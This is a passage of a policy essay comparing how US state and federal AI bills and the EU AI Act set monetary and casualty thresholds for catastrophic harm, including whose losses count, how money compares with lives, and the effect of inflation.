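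One argument for a liability shield is that damages from a single disaster could bankrupt a company that had taken reasonable care. The Price-Anderson Act limits liability for American nuclear accidents partly for this reason, but it also makes reactor operators contribute to a fund that compensates victims. The conditions for SB 3444's shield concerned safety documents, not a compensation fund.

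Cutinello, who covered a hearing on the bill for The Daily Line, calls it an OpenAI initiative. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this as a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, according to Fortune (2026). That bill would have required developers to publish a safety and child protection plan, set up reporting of risks to 50 or more people, and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Under SB 3261, a higher estimate of harm would have led to more reporting.

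Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported, according to the Daily Herald.

### The dispute over SB 1047's $500 million

Opponents of California's vetoed SB 1047 argued that its lower threshold of $500 million would cover ordinary events. Mowshowitz recalls that they made both reasonable and unreasonable claims about what might count. An ordinary cyberattack could certainly cause losses that large. Merck alone reported costs of $670 million from NotPetya, and the bill's plain word "damage" probably included lost income.

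Supporters replied that the bill also required the harm to take one of the forms it listed. If a bank used a model to write faulty trading software and lost $600 million, the loss would not have qualified unless the model's conduct met the bill's other tests, such as acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

This is a good answer for most ordinary accidents, but SB 1047's last category was much less specific. It covered other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity" to the listed ones. Opponents could fairly say that this made the list open-ended. Supporters could answer that a private trading loss, however large, is not a grave harm to public safety.

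Neither side could say exactly what the clause required, because the other categories measured severity by both mass casualties and $500 million in damage. Suppose a model's error stopped a state's welfare payments for a month and families could not pay for food or rent. To decide whether the harm was comparable to $500 million in damage, someone would have had to choose whether to count the delayed payments, the resulting debts and evictions, or the suffering. SB 53 has no such clause, and its list of qualifying conduct is closed.

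The dispute was also about the consequences of passing the threshold. Because SB 1047 could have blocked a release, an overestimate might have kept a useful product off the market. Under SB 53, the same estimate would lead to an assessment and a report. The two bills also counted different losses. An attack that destroyed $400 million of property and caused $300 million in lost income would probably have passed SB 1047's threshold, because the combined $700 million would count. On a narrow reading of SB 53, only the property damage counts, which is 40% of that bill's threshold.

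### Comparing money with lives

Every one of these thresholds sets an amount of money beside a number of people. Dividing one by the other gives an implied rate between them:

$1 billion ÷ 50 people = $20 million a person

| Text | Money | People killed or seriously injured | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft | $1 billion | 50 | $20 million |
| New York's original RAISE Act and SB 3444 | $1 billion | 100 | $10 million |
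| xAI's draft framework, February 2025 | $1 billion | 100 (deaths only) | $10 million |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Hundreds of billions | Thousands | Roughly $100 million |

American agencies compare money with lives by using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023 and updates the figure for changes in prices and incomes.

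At the department's value of $13.2 million per death, 50 deaths are equivalent to $660 million, and $1 billion is equivalent to about 76 deaths. By that standard, SB 53's casualty threshold is somewhat easier to reach than its money threshold. In the original RAISE Act, the money threshold was easier to reach, because 100 deaths are equivalent to $1.32 billion.

The difference is much larger for injuries. The department values an injury that it classes as "serious" at 10.5% of a death, or about $1.4 million. SB 53 treats serious injuries and deaths alike, so its implied value for a serious injury is about 14 times the department's.

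The rates also depend on the counting rule. If total losses are usually four times what the first victims lose, they reach $1 billion when the first victims have lost $250 million. The implied rate is then $5 million a person, measured by the first victims' losses.

Some critics of Anthropic's draft found the comparison offensive. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports the accusation that the draft would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and "monetise human life". One reply is that the two numbers are alternative triggers and don't put a price on life. Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) similarly argues that a threshold for blocking a model does not imply that smaller harms are acceptable. But Neely is uneasy about companies proposing the number, because a regulated company tends to choose one it can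 meet.

A simple example supports the reply. Suppose an incident seriously injures 45 people and destroys $900 million of property. If SB 53 priced each person at $20 million, the incident would come to $1.8 billion:

(45 × $20 million) + $900 million = $1.8 billion

An incident that harms people and causes financial losses can fall short of both thresholds because the law counts the two separately. A combined total would catch such incidents, but legislators would have to put an explicit dollar value on a life, and critics could accurately accuse them of monetising it.

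The reply is less convincing when a law also limits what governments can do below the threshold. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still act on other legal grounds, but under Anthropic's draft, a state that considered $300 million of damage catastrophic might not be able to halt the model for that reason.

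### Inflation

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act adjusts its $1 billion of harm for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, the real value of the threshold after ten years is:

$1 billion ÷ 1.03^10 ≈ $744 million

Drafts of SB 1047 included a clause that raised dollar amounts every year in line with California's consumer price index. A similar clause in SB 53 would keep the harm threshold constant in real terms, and a regulator could apply it without choosing a new number.

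People who think $1 billion is too high may prefer to let inflation lower its real value, but the effect depends on what the threshold triggers. A falling real threshold gradually adds duties under SB 53 and widens the Secretary's power under the FRONTIER Act, but under SB 3444 it would have protected developers from lawsuits over smaller and smaller disasters.

Inflation also changes how much money a threshold implicitly equates with a life, because the dollar figure loses value while the number of people stays the same. At 3% inflation a year, the Department of Transportation's $13.2 million per life would pass SB 53's implied $20 million per person in about 14 years, even if real incomes did not grow.

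The FRONTIER Act's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending are more flexible. The Under Secretary of Commerce must review them at least every two years, but can only raise them. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but argues that the Under Secretary should also be able to lower the computing threshold, in case smaller training runs start to produce equally capable models. Whether anyone should have the power to change the harm threshold is a harder question, because whoever held it could widen or narrow the government's own authority to halt models.

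### Other ways to design the threshold

A single dollar figure is only one way to design a threshold. Suppose a model attacks a logistics company, which loses $260 million to repairs and theft and $240 million in income. Its customers and suppliers lose another $700 million, so the total is $1.2 billion. The table applies several designs to this attack, using invented amounts where no law sets them.

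| Design | Rule in this example | Does the attack pass? |
|---|---|---|
| One sum, all losses | More than $1 billion | Yes, at $1.2 billion |
| One sum, closed list | More than $1 billion of the victim's own costs and lost income | No, at $500 million |
| Tiers | Report above $100 million; power to halt above $1 billion; all losses count | Yes, both tiers |
| Lower sum for direct losses | More than $250 million | Yes, at $260 million |
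| Probability and severity | Limit on the added chance of a loss above $1 billion | Cannot say from the loss alone |
| No sum | "Serious harm" | Probably |

A closed list of losses like DORA's would settle many disputes over wording, but the choice of items still matters a great deal, as the $500 million result shows. A list can also become outdated when a new kind of loss appears. King praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute because they would become outdated. The same reasoning favours putting the list in a regulation that an agency can revise.

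Tiers allow small incidents to have small consequences. The FRONTIER Act partly does this without a second dollar figure. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm, while its strongest powers apply only to catastrophic risk. The institute suspects that the sponsors set the catastrophic threshold as low as they thought they could get away with.

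A lower tier, such as $100 million, could cover costly attacks that involve neither a loss of control nor stolen weights. Tiers also make errors in an estimate less important. If an assessor is unsure whether an attack cost $800 million or $1.2 billion, the developer has to report it either way, and the estimate determines only whether the power to halt the model applies. But each additional tier creates another boundary to argue over.

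A lower threshold for direct losses would mainly save time, because repair bills and stolen funds are easier to count within 15 days than lost income at other companies. Since total losses are usually between one and five times the first victims' losses, a threshold of $200 million to $500 million for direct losses might cover many of the attacks that would eventually cost $1 billion. But it would miss attacks that do little direct damage but cause large losses further along the supply chain. For example, an attack that cost a parts maker $5 million to repair and closed car factories for a month would not meet the threshold. Legislators could avoid this by letting an attack qualify under either the direct-loss threshold or the $1 billion total. SB 53, read narrowly, excludes lost income without lowering the $1 billion threshold to compensate.

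Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose combining probability with severity in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). One of their examples is a rule that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Such a rule gives a number for the probability, which SB 53 describes only as "foreseeable and material". Other dangerous industries have similar rules. Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed in 2001 that the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if it was above 1 in 5,000 a year.

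A rule like this still needs to specify whose losses count. Suppose that, based on an insurer's catalogue of events, the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion is 1.5% counting only the first victims' losses and 7.3% counting everyone's. If a model makes every event in the catalogue 20% more likely, the chance rises by 0.3 percentage points on the first count and 1.4 on the second. If the limit is an increase of 0.5 points, the model passes on the first count but fails on the second.

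Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A company might work out how much hacking ability would add 0.5 percentage points to the risk, then test each new model for that ability. It would not have to estimate the losses again for every release, but a mistake in the original loss estimate would affect every later decision. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds, because companies have an interest in setting them high.

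The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by the type of harm, with no monetary threshold. The incident must lead directly or indirectly to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to property.

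This suits early reports because a developer can usually identify a power grid failure long before anyone knows what it cost. It also covers a cybersecurity breach whose victims have not yet lost any money. But the word "serious" leaves much of the judgement about property damage to the developer. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that neither the code nor the European Commission's guidelines on serious incidents bind companies or courts, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on its own reading.

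A vague word like "serious" is easier to accept when it triggers a report than when it lets the government halt a model. A developer who is unsure whether $80 million of damage is serious can report it with little downside. If the government could suspend a model on the same basis, the developer would want to know in advance how much damage was enough, and a judge reviewing the order would need some standard to apply. Dropping the dollar threshold therefore works best for incident reports, while a power to halt models or a shield from lawsuits needs a clearer boundary and a rule for which losses count towards it.
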